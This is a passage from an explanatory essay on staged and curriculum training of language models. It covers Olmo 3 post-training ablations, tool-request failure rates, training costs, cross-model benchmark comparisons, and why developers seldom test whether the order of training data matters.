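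At update 163, 2.4% of tool requests failed in the staged version of the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 21.5% in the direct version. With 27 billion parameters, the rates were 0.3% and 0.9%. The larger model's low failure rates in both versions fit Hase and colleagues' suggestion that a more capable pretrained model needs less of a curriculum. This is only a partial test, because a working tool request doesn't guarantee a good report, and the staged version's extra training may explain some of its advantage at 4 billion parameters.

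The order of post-training methods in Olmo 3 is another kind of staging. Ettinger and colleagues tested whether the 7-billion-parameter model needed preference training between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These are its average scores on ten benchmarks:

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Average |
|---|---|
| none | 70.1% |
| preference training | 72.7% |
| reinforcement learning | 71.9% |
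| preference training, then reinforcement learning | 74.1% |

Preference training added 2.2 points even when reinforcement learning followed. No run used the opposite order, so we know that adding the stage helped but not that it had to come first. The training method mattered more than the difficulty of the material. Fine-tuning a development version of the model on the strong answers alone lowered its average from 70.3% to 64.5%, while training it to prefer those same answers over a weak model's raised the average to 72.9%.

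### Why common use doesn't show need

Training in stages helps developers whether or not the order of the data affects what the model learns. While the Olmo team was still pretraining, they could develop the mid-training data on earlier versions of the model. They also had more time to prepare the mathematics and reasoning data, because they could do so after the main run had started. For mathematics alone, they considered 25 sources in about 80 short runs, most of them with no more than 10 billion tokens. Testing each source in a full pretraining run would have been impossible.

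Developers also have little reason to test a choice that already works. The full Olmo run took 56 days and cost about $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour, mostly for pretraining. A second full-size run with the mid-training data mixed in from the start would have cost almost as much. Reinforcement learning is cheaper, but Ettinger and colleagues write that those experiments were also too long and expensive for them to test every choice of data and algorithm. They developed the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it to the larger one. The tool-use results for the weather agent suggest that a stage can help only small models. Developers who work this way would carry such a stage over to the larger model without noticing.

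Comparing finished models from different developers doesn't isolate the effect of data order. The extended Olmo 3 Think scored 78.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 70.9% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, which had trained on about six times as many tokens. On a set of logic puzzles, Qwen3 scored 88.3% and Olmo 3 Think scored 80.1%. The two models differ in their data, the size of their training runs and every stage of post-training, so neither result can be attributed to the order of the data.

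Recipes also change between versions for several reasons at once. To train agents, the GLM team alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the improved model's own answers, and gradually made the tasks harder. For the next generation, *GLM-5* (2026) describes replacing this loop with algorithms that learn continuously from long interactions. Neither the old method's success nor its replacement shows how much the rising difficulty mattered.

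The developers of the strongest closed models publish much less. When the GLM team plotted coding scores against model size, they had to list the proprietary models' sizes as unknown. Companies that keep even the number of parameters secret are unlikely to reveal the order of their training data. They may have run the controlled comparisons missing from the open recipes, or they may use elaborate curricula they have never tested.
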